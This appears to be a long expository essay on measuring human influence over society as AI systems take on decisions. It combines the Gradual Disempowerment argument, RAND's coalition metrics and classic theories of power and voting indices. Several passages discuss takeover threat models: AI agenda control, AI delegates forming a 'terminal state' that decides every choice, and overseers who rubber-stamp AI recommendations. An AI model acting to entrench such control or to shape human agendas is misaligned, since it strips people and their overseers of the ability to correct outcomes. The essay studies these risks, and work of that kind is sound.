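# Measuring collective human influence over society

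## What is meant by human influence over civilization, and why try to measure it?

Collective human influence over society is the extent to which what a society does, from the laws it passes to the goods it makes, depends on what its people want. Political scientists have long studied the influence that some people have over others. The influence that people as a whole have over their civilization has received less attention, since there seemed little reason to study it while people made all the decisions. AI systems now recommend many decisions and make some themselves, so how to tell whether people's influence is falling has become a practical question.

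Much of the current interest dates from January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Disempowerment here means a lasting fall in human influence, whether or not people's welfare also falls. By October 2026, the idea had reached the mainstream press, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoting a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem."

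### The argument from dependence

Economies, states and cultures broadly produce outcomes that people like, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees this. They attribute these outcomes to two kinds of human influence. Explicit influence is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from each system's dependence on human labour and cooperation. A company has to offer terms that staff will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can refuse or delay. Nobody designed this dependence as a means of control, and its importance is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human workers.

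If AI can do the work more cheaply, employers and governments depend less on people, and the implicit channel weakens. The explicit channels then weaken too, since most people buy things with their wages and the possibility of a strike or mutiny helps give many votes their force. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Losses of influence in one system also spread to the others. For example, firms that have replaced their workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, adds that decision-makers who resist the competitive pressure to replace people will lose their positions to others who don't.

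Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a partial precedent. The governments of these countries live on oil or other resource income rather than on taxing their citizens' work, so they have less reason to bargain with their citizens. Rentier states still need people to pump the oil and guard the ministries, but they show the same mechanism at work without AI.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a serious reply. It accepts that AI may come to produce most of what people watch and read, but points out that people who still own most of the money will decide what sells. On that view, the likely result is highly concentrated economic power among some humans, not the disempowerment of humanity. Whether this is reassuring depends on who counts as "humanity."

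The implicit channel also covers two things, workers' leverage and good treatment that doesn't depend on it. Workers who can withhold their labour have leverage, so they could have pressed for something else if they had wanted it. But a government may also keep its workers healthy simply because healthy workers pay more tax, whatever the workers think about it. A farmer feeds a plough horse for a similar reason, and the horse has no influence over the farm. When human labour is no longer needed, people could therefore lose influence, or they could lose good treatment that never depended on it, and an adequate measure has to distinguish these losses.

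### What Kulveit and colleagues propose to track

Kulveit and colleagues also list quantities that someone could monitor in each of the three systems. The table shows the main ones, with a reason for caution about each.

| System | Proposed quantities | How they could rise with human influence unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted apart from the shares of labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the scale of AI spending without supervision | Owners and customers go on setting the aims while AI does more of the work |
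| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become | Audiences go on choosing what they watch, and producers follow them |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a proxy for how hard it is for people to follow; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and propaganda | A legislature uses AI to draft exactly what its voters asked for |

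Nearly everything in the middle column measures how much AI does. This is evidence about human influence only if more AI means less influence, which is disputed. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, it would not follow that they had lost power in any important sense. It suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people using AI in a given sector.

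A measure of influence can also be circular. A central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that human influence will fall as society depends less on human labour. Measuring influence by the share of work that humans do would make that claim true by definition. To test it, a researcher needs a measure of influence that could hold steady while the human share of work fell.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their open questions include how to tell beneficial augmentation of people from harmful displacement of their influence, where the tipping points lie, and how to measure whether an intervention has helped. They define "disempowered" only loosely, and they give no formula for influence, no way to combine the indicators into one figure, and no threshold for concern. These omissions are not a serious fault in a paper meant to describe a risk, but they leave the measurement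 problem largely unsolved.

Later work has only partly filled this gap. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, reported in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics existed for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They proposed some of their own, which count the groups able to settle a decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) called for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for the narrower case of military systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) wrote human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but warned that the interval was "not a calibrated scale", so the number shows little beyond whether agency is higher or lower.

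The reason to try anyway is that human influence could erode gradually, through decisions to hand tasks to AI that may each be sensible on their own. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes thousands or millions of such decisions adding up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. If he is right, no single event would make the change obvious, and only a record kept over years could show the trend. Moon and Boudreaux add that the problem is urgent because, according to several theories, once the erosion passes some threshold, people may lose the skills and institutions they would need to take decisions back.

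### Five ideas in one town budget

Writers on this subject switch freely between the terms "influence", "control", "agency", "participation" and "economic relevance". A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A town's finance officer used to draft its annual budget. An AI system now drafts it, and the seven councillors approve it unanimously without changes. The draft allocates $900,000 to the library.

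*Participation* means taking part in a process, whether or not doing so changes the result. The councillors participated, and so did any residents who filled in the town's survey.

*Control* is the ability to direct a process and correct it when it goes wrong. The councillors have this formally, since they can amend or reject the draft, but in practice it depends on whether seven part-time politicians can find the mistakes in 300 pages in the week they have to read them.

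*Agency* is broader and belongs to people rather than to any one decision. Boudreaux calls it "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". Councillors who gradually forget how to prepare a budget lose some agency, even in a year when the draft budget matches what they would have written.

*Economic relevance* is the degree to which the town depends on its residents' work. Suppose a data centre pays most of the town's taxes. The budget would balance even if all the residents stopped working, and they could still vote out the council. They have lost most of their economic relevance but may have kept their influence.

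People have *influence* over a decision if it would have been different had they wanted something different. Suppose 40% of residents wanted longer library hours, and the library received $900,000. If it would have received $1.3 million had 70% wanted longer hours, the residents had influence over that line of the budget. If it would still have received $900,000, they had none, no matter how many surveys they filled in.

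The unanimous vote does not show which case the town is in, because councillors would pass the draft unchanged whether they had read every page and liked it or had never opened it. RAND suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, along with how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is one of the simplest indicators available, but it would be zero in both cases. A falling rate could mean that people have stopped paying attention or that the recommendations have improved.

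One way to find out is to plant errors in the draft. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. If someone planted ten bad lines in the town's budget, an attentive council might catch nine and a rubber-stamping council one. A commenter on the post objected that such tests tend to catch failures that are easy to stage and miss institutional ones, such as an official who spots an error but keeps quiet for fear of liability. The test also doesn't measure the residents' influence, since councillors could catch all ten errors and still ignore what residents want.

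### A working definition and its rivals

The working definition of influence, contained in the library question, is the extent to which outcomes would have been different if the people concerned had wanted or chosen differently. Let O(w) be the outcome when people want w and everything else stays as it is. People have influence if O(w′) differs from O(w) for some other set of wants w′ that they might realistically have had. They have more influence when the difference is larger and when it holds for a wider range of wants. This definition is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened if something had been different. Influence is hard to measure mainly because nobody observes both O(w) and O(w′) in the same town in the same year.

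Some people will dislike what this definition implies. For example, if an AI system accurately identified residents' wishes and acted on them, the residents would still have a great deal of influence, even if none of them ever voted or attended a meeting.

People who find that conclusion wrong may prefer the first rival, under which influence means taking part. Participation is easy to count, and people who keep taking part may retain the skills they would need if they had to take over again. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the groups that make high-stakes decisions. But participation can continue after it stops having an effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which democratic procedures continue formally but make little difference to what the state does, and counting voters would not reveal the change.

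The second rival treats influence as a capacity, meaning what people could bring about if they tried. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales draws on an established distinction between power over other people and the power to do things. Someone can have the second kind without using it. Many theorists of democracy think similarly. On the dominant view, political equality requires that people have equal opportunity for influence, even if they don't all exert the same amount. These theorists have a good argument from apathy. If one citizen loves politics and another would rather spend the time on a hobby, it is hard to see what is wrong with the first having more effect.

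Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, answers with a case from Australian history. In 1962 Australia gave First Nations adults the right to vote in federal elections, but until 1983 it exempted them from the enrolment that was compulsory for everyone else. National turnout in those years was about 95%, while First Nations turnout was, by many accounts, significantly lower. Wodak argues that First Nations citizens had the same opportunity for influence as other Australians but exerted less influence, and that this made them less than political equals.

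The case also shows that the working definition, which refers to what people "wanted or chose", is ambiguous. Suppose one group of 1,000 citizens has a turnout of 95% and another has a hypothetical turnout of 50%. If 100 people in each group change their minds about a policy and vote at the same rate as the rest of their group, 95 votes move in the first group and 50 in the second. If we vary only what people want, the second group has roughly half the influence. If we also vary whether they choose to vote, the gap disappears, because everyone in the second group could have turned out. Anyone using the definition therefore has to say which of the two they are varying. The choice matters for AI. People might keep every legal right to decide but stop using it because going along with a recommendation is easier. Their influence in the first sense would then fall, while their influence in the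 second sense would stay the same.

Another weakness of capacity as a measure is that an option is of little use to people who do not know what it does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. That person can in some sense do anything, but is not much more powerful than before.

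### From an idea to a measure

Social scientists call influence a construct, meaning an abstract property that nobody can observe directly. An indicator is something observable that serves as evidence about a construct, as the override rate might for influence. Construct validity is how well an indicator tracks its construct, and researchers have to investigate it separately. The unit of analysis is the entity to which a researcher ascribes the influence, which may be a person, a group, an institution or humanity as a whole.

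Studies that use similar terms often have different units of analysis. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in individual people's use of AI models. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a compound measure of the power that different groups of actors have to shape the AI industry and its surroundings. Neither result would directly show whether humanity is losing influence. People might defer to a chatbot about their private lives while governing themselves as well as before, and power might pass from one human group to another without changing the total that humans hold.

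Anyone proposing a measure of human influence first has to say whose influence it covers. Bales defines disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization, which excludes a world under the whims of a single human dictator. In that world, a measure for humanity as a whole could stay high while nearly everyone was powerless.

A measure of human influence also has to specify what the influence is over. Residents may decide the library's opening hours but have no say in whether a data centre is built in their town. An index that counted all decisions equally could rise as people gained control of many small matters and lost control of a few large ones.

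Finally, a measure needs a baseline. This year's influence could be compared with last year's, with an estimate of what it would be without AI, or with an ideal in which outcomes follow people's wishes completely. These baselines can give different results. A town whose residents never had much say over their budget would score badly against the ideal but show no decline when the AI system arrived.

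## How have social scientists turned power into something observable?

In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists argued over who really governed American cities but had no agreed way of checking. Many of them adopted or disputed a definition from *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl. He held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For this purpose, he used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably.

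The most important word in Dahl's definition is "otherwise". He imagines a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they were going to do it anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he sends them left at a junction where they would normally go straight on.

### Dahl's formula

"The President has power over Congress" is true but not very informative. Dahl wanted an observer to record four more things. The *base* is the set of resources an actor can draw on, such as a president's veto, patronage and popularity. The *means* are what the actor does with them, for instance promising someone a judgeship. The *scope* is the set of responses that the actor can affect, such as votes on tax bills. The *amount* is the difference that the actor's move makes to the probability of the response:

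M = P(B does x if A does w) − P(B does x if A does not do w)

Suppose that a council approves 60% of the building projects that a residents' association endorses, and 20% of otherwise similar projects that it does not endorse. M is the difference between the two rates, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the rates were equal, M would be zero and the association would have no power over the council through its endorsements, however often the council agreed with it. M is negative when a request makes the requested action less likely, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming because he was asked.

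The amount of power depends on the means used to exert it. In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1%, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. A few ignored requests therefore don't show that the professor has no power over the student.

Comparing amounts of power is harder. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. There is no valid general way to combine the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. A single figure for human influence over a civilization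 would have to combine influence over library hours, tax law and decisions about war, which requires weights that the formula doesn't provide.

### The chameleon

Dahl and two colleagues tried to apply the idea to 34 United States senators who served from 1946 to 1954. Ideally they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or stayed out of it. But nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves as a substitute. In its simplest form, the resulting measure is the share of bills that pass when a senator votes for them minus the share that pass when he votes against them. (The actual ranking compared senators in pairs, but it had the same weakness.)

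Suppose a senator has no opinions and votes with whichever side he guesses will win. If he always guesses correctly, every bill he supports passes and every bill he opposes fails. His score is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible, although the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The satellite is a special case who copies one powerful colleague and so earns the same score.

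If most members of a council always voted as an AI system recommended, each of them would be a satellite in this sense. They would still look highly effective from their voting records, because they would usually be on the winning side.

Solving this problem requires finding out what people did before the outcome was settled. Dahl gives the example of a corporation whose president announces policies that his officials promptly carry out. The president seems to be in charge until someone discovers that the head of the sales department suggested every policy. For a council, the equivalent would be a dated record of who first proposed each change and who had seen the AI system's recommendation by then. Dahl doubted that researchers would often get such observations, since they were scarce even for the Senate, a relatively visible body. He still thought the formula worth keeping because it lets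 researchers say exactly how the measures available to them fall short.

### Reputations, decisions and resources

One simple way to find out who has power is to ask. Floyd Hunter, who studied Atlanta in the early 1950s, gave local leaders a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project that needed leaders nearly everyone would accept. He inferred from their answers a pyramid of power with a few people at the top. Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between taxes, schools and attracting new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same few people dominated every issue or different people dominated different ones. In a survey of research on power, Scott (2012) describes what this reputational method studies as "images of power". These images can overstate or understate officials' power. Officials who feel in charge may be following a computer's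 recommendation every time, and officials who complain that "the computer decides" may be using it as an excuse.

Dahl's own study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), followed decisions instead. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated proposals. These were different people in each area, a finding that became known as the pluralist conclusion. This method is at least based on what happened, but it is only as good as the choice of decisions. An observer who picked three areas that AI had hardly touched would conclude that human influence was still strong.

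The remaining shortcut is to count resources. Baldwin writes in *Power and International Relations* that observers in the eighteenth century already measured the power of states by their population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. The modern Composite Index of National Capability averages a state's share of the world total in six quantities, including population, energy consumption and military spending. A state that doubled its energy consumption would score higher even if it got its way no more often than before.

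Baldwin compares such indices to judging a hand of cards without knowing whether the game is poker or bridge. Estimating Guatemala's power requires knowing whether it is in a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade negotiation with the United States. The same resource can even be a liability, as when a stockpile of arms that deters one neighbour starts an arms race with another.

Resources have not always brought control. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, suggest that the United States mistook the instruments of power for power itself when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's government during the Chinese civil war. They also cite American dealings with Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s. The United States was by far the strongest member of the Western alliance and wanted to limit independent nuclear forces. But its main means of pressure was to withdraw its protection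 from Europe. That would have been a disaster for the United States too, so de Gaulle could build his own nuclear force while still under American protection.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, which is also a measure of resources. If that share rises, there is reason to expect people's influence to fall, much as there is reason to expect a state with a shrinking army to lose wars, but the rise doesn't show that people's influence has fallen.

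### What never comes to a decision

Both the formula and the New Haven study rely on observing events, but Bachrach and Baratz argued that some of the most important power prevents events from happening. Their 1963 paper describes a nondecision-making situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. Their example comes from a study of a small American town known as Springdale. The school administrators had serious complaints but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. A record of the town's decisions would therefore contain no sign of the conflict.

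Bachrach and Baratz accept that nobody can observe a nondecision, but argue that an observer can find evidence of what surrounds it. Without such evidence, an investigator with strong political views could blame the powerful for any of the countless things that didn't happen in Springdale. An observer can interview the administrators to find the grievance, and document the customs and rules that made raising it seem pointless. Finding both is evidence that power kept the issue off the agenda.

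The reply works for grievances that somebody will admit to, but it doesn't identify what kept them off the agenda. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept fails to separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that lose out to a general bias in the political system. The distinction may not matter much to the administrators in Springdale, but it would matter to someone trying to establish whether an AI system had reduced people's influence. Suppose the AI system that drafts a town's budget never offers the council an option for an evening bus, although residents on the edge of town have wanted one for years. The omission might come from the AI system, the town's instructions, or old budgets that also left out the bus. Finding the grievance would show that the residents lack influence over the bus. To blame the AI system, the observer would also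 need to know whether the previous finance officer used to include the bus among the options.

In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power. The first two are winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda. The third is shaping what people want, so that they have no grievance to suppress. Even the reply about Springdale fails here, since an interviewer would find contented people. The observer has to argue that they would have wanted something else if nobody had shaped their wants, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle that.

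One approach is to appeal to people's real interests. Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with poisonous air. That looks like domination if the workers had nothing to lose from clean air. Baldwin points out that Lukes repeatedly assumed cleaner air would not eliminate jobs, and that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". Workers who expected to lose their jobs might have had good reasons to keep quiet. In his 2005 second edition, Lukes conceded that people have multiple, conflicting interests. He also gave up the claim that power over people must harm them, since teaching and parenting are counterexamples. Baldwin takes the more useful lesson from Dahl, which is to define power and interests separately and then check in each case whether an exercise of power served anyone's interests.

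Even with that separation, the third dimension of power remains a problem for the working definition of influence. If something shapes what residents want and then gives it to them, outcomes still vary with their wants, so the residents have influence under the definition.

Accounts of how power has been studied now usually follow Lukes's three dimensions and say that Dahl recognized only one. Baldwin thinks this is unfair. Dahl's *Who Governs?* used six working measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them, the ability to initiate or veto proposals. Baldwin argues that later readers mistook this criticism of one indicator for a refutation of the concept it was meant to measure.

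### Anticipated reactions

A person can also have influence without doing anything, because others guess what the person would do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate it with a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. All of his proposals become law, and he seems to dominate Congress.

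A president might want twenty bills, drop the twelve that Congress would reject, and send the other eight, all of which pass. His success rate is 100% for the bills he sent but 40% for the bills he wanted. Congress has blocked twelve bills without holding a vote or making a threat, so an observer who records only what its members do will miss that influence.

Dahl's formula compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does not, and he requires A's act to come before B's response. Nagel (1968) argued in *Some questions about the concept of power* that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. In his 1975 book, *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, he proposed instead that an actor has power over an outcome when the actor's preferences about that outcome help to cause it. By this definition, A can have power without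 acting. In the president's case, Congress had influence over the list of bills because the list would have changed if its members had wanted different things. Baldwin reports that Dahl adopted the change in 1976, mainly because it made anticipated reactions easier to handle.

The working definition of influence derives directly from Nagel's, and later researchers have tried to estimate influence in this sense by regressing policy on public opinion. Nagel's definition also requires a specific outcome. Baldwin quotes him as saying that "X has power" may seem sensible, but "X causes" is nonsense without saying what X causes.

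However, preferences are harder to observe than actions. An investigator can count the bills a president sends to Congress, but has to ask or infer what each member wanted. The investigator also has to rule out coincidence, since an outcome can match what someone wants even if that person had no influence on it.

A council may pass an AI-drafted budget without changes because the councillors approve of it or because they aren't paying attention. The drafting system may also have learned what the councillors reject and stopped proposing it, which would be an example of anticipated reactions. The council could then have considerable influence over the budget even though its override rate is zero. To detect this influence, someone would have to change what the councillors object to and see whether the next draft changes.

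### Five definitions, one case

By the early 1960s there were several formal definitions of power. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five of them, by Shapley and Shubik, March, Dahl, Cartwright, and Karlsson, and showed that they did not all measure the same quantity. He imagined three people who have equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence each other, and worked out what each definition implies.

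| Definition | What counts as power | Result for the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | The chance of being the voter who completes a majority | 1/3 each |
| March | The ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes | All equal, with no number attached |
| Dahl | The change one person makes to the probability of another's action | 0 for every pair |
| Cartwright | The strongest push one person can exert on another, less resistance | 0 for every pair |
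| Karlsson | How far one person can raise or lower another's rewards | 0 for every pair |

So the same three people either share power equally or have none at all, depending on the definition. Riker traces this split to two ideas of what a cause is. In everyday speech, a cause is a recipe for producing an effect, such as heating iron to make it glow. Definitions of power over another person follow this model and describe what A can do to make B act. In the other view, a cause is a full set of necessary and sufficient conditions for an event, so the analyst starts from the outcome and asks how everyone involved contributed to it. Riker's first impulse was to banish the word "power". Failing that, he wanted anyone defining it to state which idea of cause they relied on.

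His comparison matters for measuring human influence because, on the Shapley–Shubik definition, the participants' power always adds up to 1. If one person loses some, others must gain it. Suppose a committee of three people always does what an AI system advises. If only the three people are listed as participants, their combined power is 1, however closely they follow the advice. An analyst could add the AI system to the list, but the total would still be 1, because the definition always divides all the power among the listed participants.

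On Dahl's definition, by contrast, everyone's power can be zero. That possibility matters because Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence in which no AI system needs to seize power, and a measure whose total cannot fall is poorly suited to detecting such a loss.

It also bears on an older dispute about whether power can exist without somebody holding it. Hayward and Lukes (2012) take opposing sides in *Nobody to shoot*. Clarissa Hayward argues that students of power should examine constraints that come from social structure, because people made them and can often change them. Competitive pressure on firms to replace their staff could be one such constraint, even if no manager wants the overall result. Others reserve the word "power" for agents. Someone measuring human influence can accept that narrower definition and ask only whether outcomes still depend on what people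 want.

### When one party is an AI system

Dahl restricted his formula to relations among people, mostly because he thought those would give researchers enough to study, but the arithmetic works without the restriction. If a council funds 90% of the items that an AI system recommends and 30% of comparable items that it doesn't recommend, then M, the system's effect on the council, is 0.6. Dahl says that M does not depend on the actor's intentions, so researchers can calculate it without settling whether the system wants the items funded.

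Other theories are harder to apply when software makes the decisions. Bachrach and Baratz define power more narrowly than Dahl: A has power over B only if B complies for fear of losing something it values more than what it would gain by refusing. Citizens can have this kind of power over councillors, who want to be re-elected, but it is much less clear that they can have it over the software that drafts the budget. If officials hand their decisions to such a system, the threat of losing office can affect those decisions only through people in a position to reconfigure the system, and only if they know how.

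Nagel's definition requires only the party whose power is in question to have wants. For human influence, that party is human, so the definition applies whether officials, software or both produce the outcome. It is harder to apply to claims about the power *of* an AI system. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) restricts social power to intentional agents and tests for it by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Applying this test to an AI system presupposes that the system can favour things.

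Abizadeh is more helpful on people whose wishes AI fulfils unasked. He describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate what he wants and do it. Some philosophers would deny that this is power, because the godfather does nothing. Brian Barry, for example, distinguished people who exercise power from those who passively benefit from what others do. Abizadeh answers that not having to act is a sign of how powerful the godfather is. This is convincing if the henchmen would have served different wishes just as faithfully, but would be much less so if they had one fixed routine that he happened to like, and the same goes for residents who get exactly the budget they would have wished for.

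Applying these theories to humanity as a whole raises another problem. Dahl's A and B are both people or groups of people, so if A is everyone, nobody is left to be B. Adding up the power people have over one another would measure how unequal they are, or how much they interfere in each other's lives. A measure of collective influence has to replace B with outcomes, as Nagel did, and some of those outcomes will be the behaviour of machines.

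Influence over a machine is in one respect easier to observe, because the machine can be run again with one input changed. Nobody could rerun a Senate vote with a senator silent instead of lobbying for the bill, but a town could give its drafting system the same accounts twice, once with a survey in which 40% of residents want longer library hours and once with a survey in which 70% do. If the system's output varies from run to run anyway, the town would need to repeat each version several times. A consistent difference between the drafts would show that residents' reported wishes influence the draft. It wouldn't show what the council would do with each draft, and in studying that the town would face the same difficulties that Dahl had with the Senate.

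## Can influence be read off the rules by which decisions are made?

Dahl and his colleagues could not tell from senators' votes who had influenced whom. Another approach uses only a body's decision rules. If five people decide by majority, an analyst can list every way they might vote and count how often one person's vote would change the result. This requires no interviews or voting records, and the answer stays the same whoever holds the seats.

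A participant whose change of vote would change the result is *pivotal*. How often participants are pivotal can differ greatly from their share of the votes. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf analysed the board that governed Nassau County, New York. On his account, its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could reach 16 together, but one of them with all three small members had at most 14. The small members, who had five votes between them, could therefore never change a result.

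### Two indices of voting power

A member's *Banzhaf index* is the share of the ways the other members could vote in which that member's vote decides the outcome. In a committee of five that decides by majority, the other four can vote in 16 ways. The fifth member's vote decides the outcome when exactly two of them vote yes, which happens in 6 of the 16, so the index is 6/16 = 0.375.

The Banzhaf index is Dahl's measure in another form. *Voting Power* (2012) writes it as the probability that a proposal passes if the member votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if the member votes no. For the committee, these probabilities are 11/16 and 5/16, and the difference is again 0.375. Dahl needed to observe both probabilities, whereas Banzhaf calculated them by assuming that every pattern of votes is equally likely.

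Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954. It assumes that members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible orders in which that member completes the majority. In the committee of five, the third member to join always completes the majority, and each member comes third in one-fifth of the orders, so everyone's index is 0.2.

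*Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) describes Philip Straffin's comparison of the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. Suppose each member votes yes with some probability. If we draw that probability at random for each member separately, a member's chance of being pivotal equals the Banzhaf index. If we draw one probability for everybody, so that some proposals are popular all round and others are not, it equals the Shapley–Shubik index. Kurz (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, showed that the Shapley–Shubik index fits a wider range of cases, in which votes may depend on one another as long as the members are interchangeable. Straffin concluded that the two indices measure the same thing under different assumptions. *Voting Power* disputes this because the match between his model and the Shapley–Shubik index fails once a few members can abstain.

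The choice of index can greatly affect a voter's measured influence. Suppose one shareholder owns 400 of a company's 1,000 shares, 600 others own one each, and a motion needs 501 votes. The large shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index is about 0.67. Her Banzhaf index is almost exactly 1, because if the other 600 vote by coin flip, close to 300 will vote yes, and her vote decides the outcome whenever that number is between 101 and 500. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which studies the International Monetary Fund, cites the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tended to understate the actual influence of the largest member in real bodies with a similar distribution of votes.

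The Council of the European Union may be the opposite case. If people's preferences resemble those of their compatriots but are unrelated to those of people in other countries, a delegate's chance of casting the decisive vote approaches the Shapley–Shubik index as the assembly grows. So an analyst who wants to work from the rules alone still has to make an assumption about behaviour, namely how people tend to vote.

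### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux apply this kind of reasoning to bodies in which AI systems take part. They use a model from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn members' preferences into collective choices, and analyze coalitions instead of single voters. A coalition is *decisive* if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the coalition does. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

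Three proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the number of people and AI systems in each minimal one. In a committee of three people and two AI delegates that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision. There are therefore 16 decisive coalitions (10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and the full committee), and the 10 groups of three are minimal. Of these 10, one contains all three people, six contain two people and one AI delegate, and three contain one person and both AI delegates.

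*Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) gives a method for calculating both of the older indices from this list of minimal coalitions alone, so a complete list is enough to work out everyone's voting power too. The coalitions can't be worked out from the indices, however, because each member of the mixed committee has a Banzhaf index of 0.375, exactly as in a committee of five people.

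Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI can reduce human agency. *Human disenfranchisement* reduces the number of people in decision-making roles. *AI enfranchisement* gives AI systems their own decision-making power, which changes who makes up the decisive groups. *AI agenda control* lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. The table shows the first two routes in a hypothetical committee that always uses majority rule. Where AI delegates always vote alike, the table counts only the coalitions that could form.

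| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all human | Seats in each | Banzhaf index of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Three people, two independent AI delegates | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Three people, two AI delegates that always vote alike | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Two people, three AI delegates that always vote alike | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

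Removing two people from the five-person committee raises the voting power of each remaining member from 0.375 to 0.5. Averaging over current members would therefore show a gain in human influence, but the average over the original five falls to 0.3 because two of them now have no voting power.

Adding two independent AI delegates then returns three of the columns to their original values, and the change shows only in the composition of the coalitions. Any two people could previously settle a decision themselves, but now they need the third person or an AI delegate to agree. This is a good reason to record composition separately, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend.

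### The end state

The last row is an instance of what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. This coalition is closely related to the dictator in Arrow's theorem, which concerns the procedures that can turn individual preferences into a collective ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Suppose there are at least three options, and a procedure has to produce a consistent ranking whatever people prefer, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. In a finite group, such a procedure always makes one person a dictator. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters and reverse mathematics* describes a version of the result by Kirman and Sondermann in terms of decisive coalitions. For a finite group, it implies that the decisive coalitions are exactly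 those containing the dictator, so the only minimal one is the dictator alone.

Whether a single minimal coalition is a bad sign depends on who is in it. A jury that must agree unanimously to convict or acquit has only one, consisting of all twelve members, yet nobody would say that the jurors have lost their agency.

Moon and Boudreaux treat the end state as the point of irreversibility. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux gives two reasons besides the loss of skills why people might not get out of it: the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, and removing them from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The end state is hard to leave because "all choices" includes the choice of who decides. By contrast, a town could let one AI system make every decision about its traffic lights and still switch it off at the next council meeting. A useful record would therefore list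 the coalitions that can change the rules separately from those that can act under them.

### Control of the agenda

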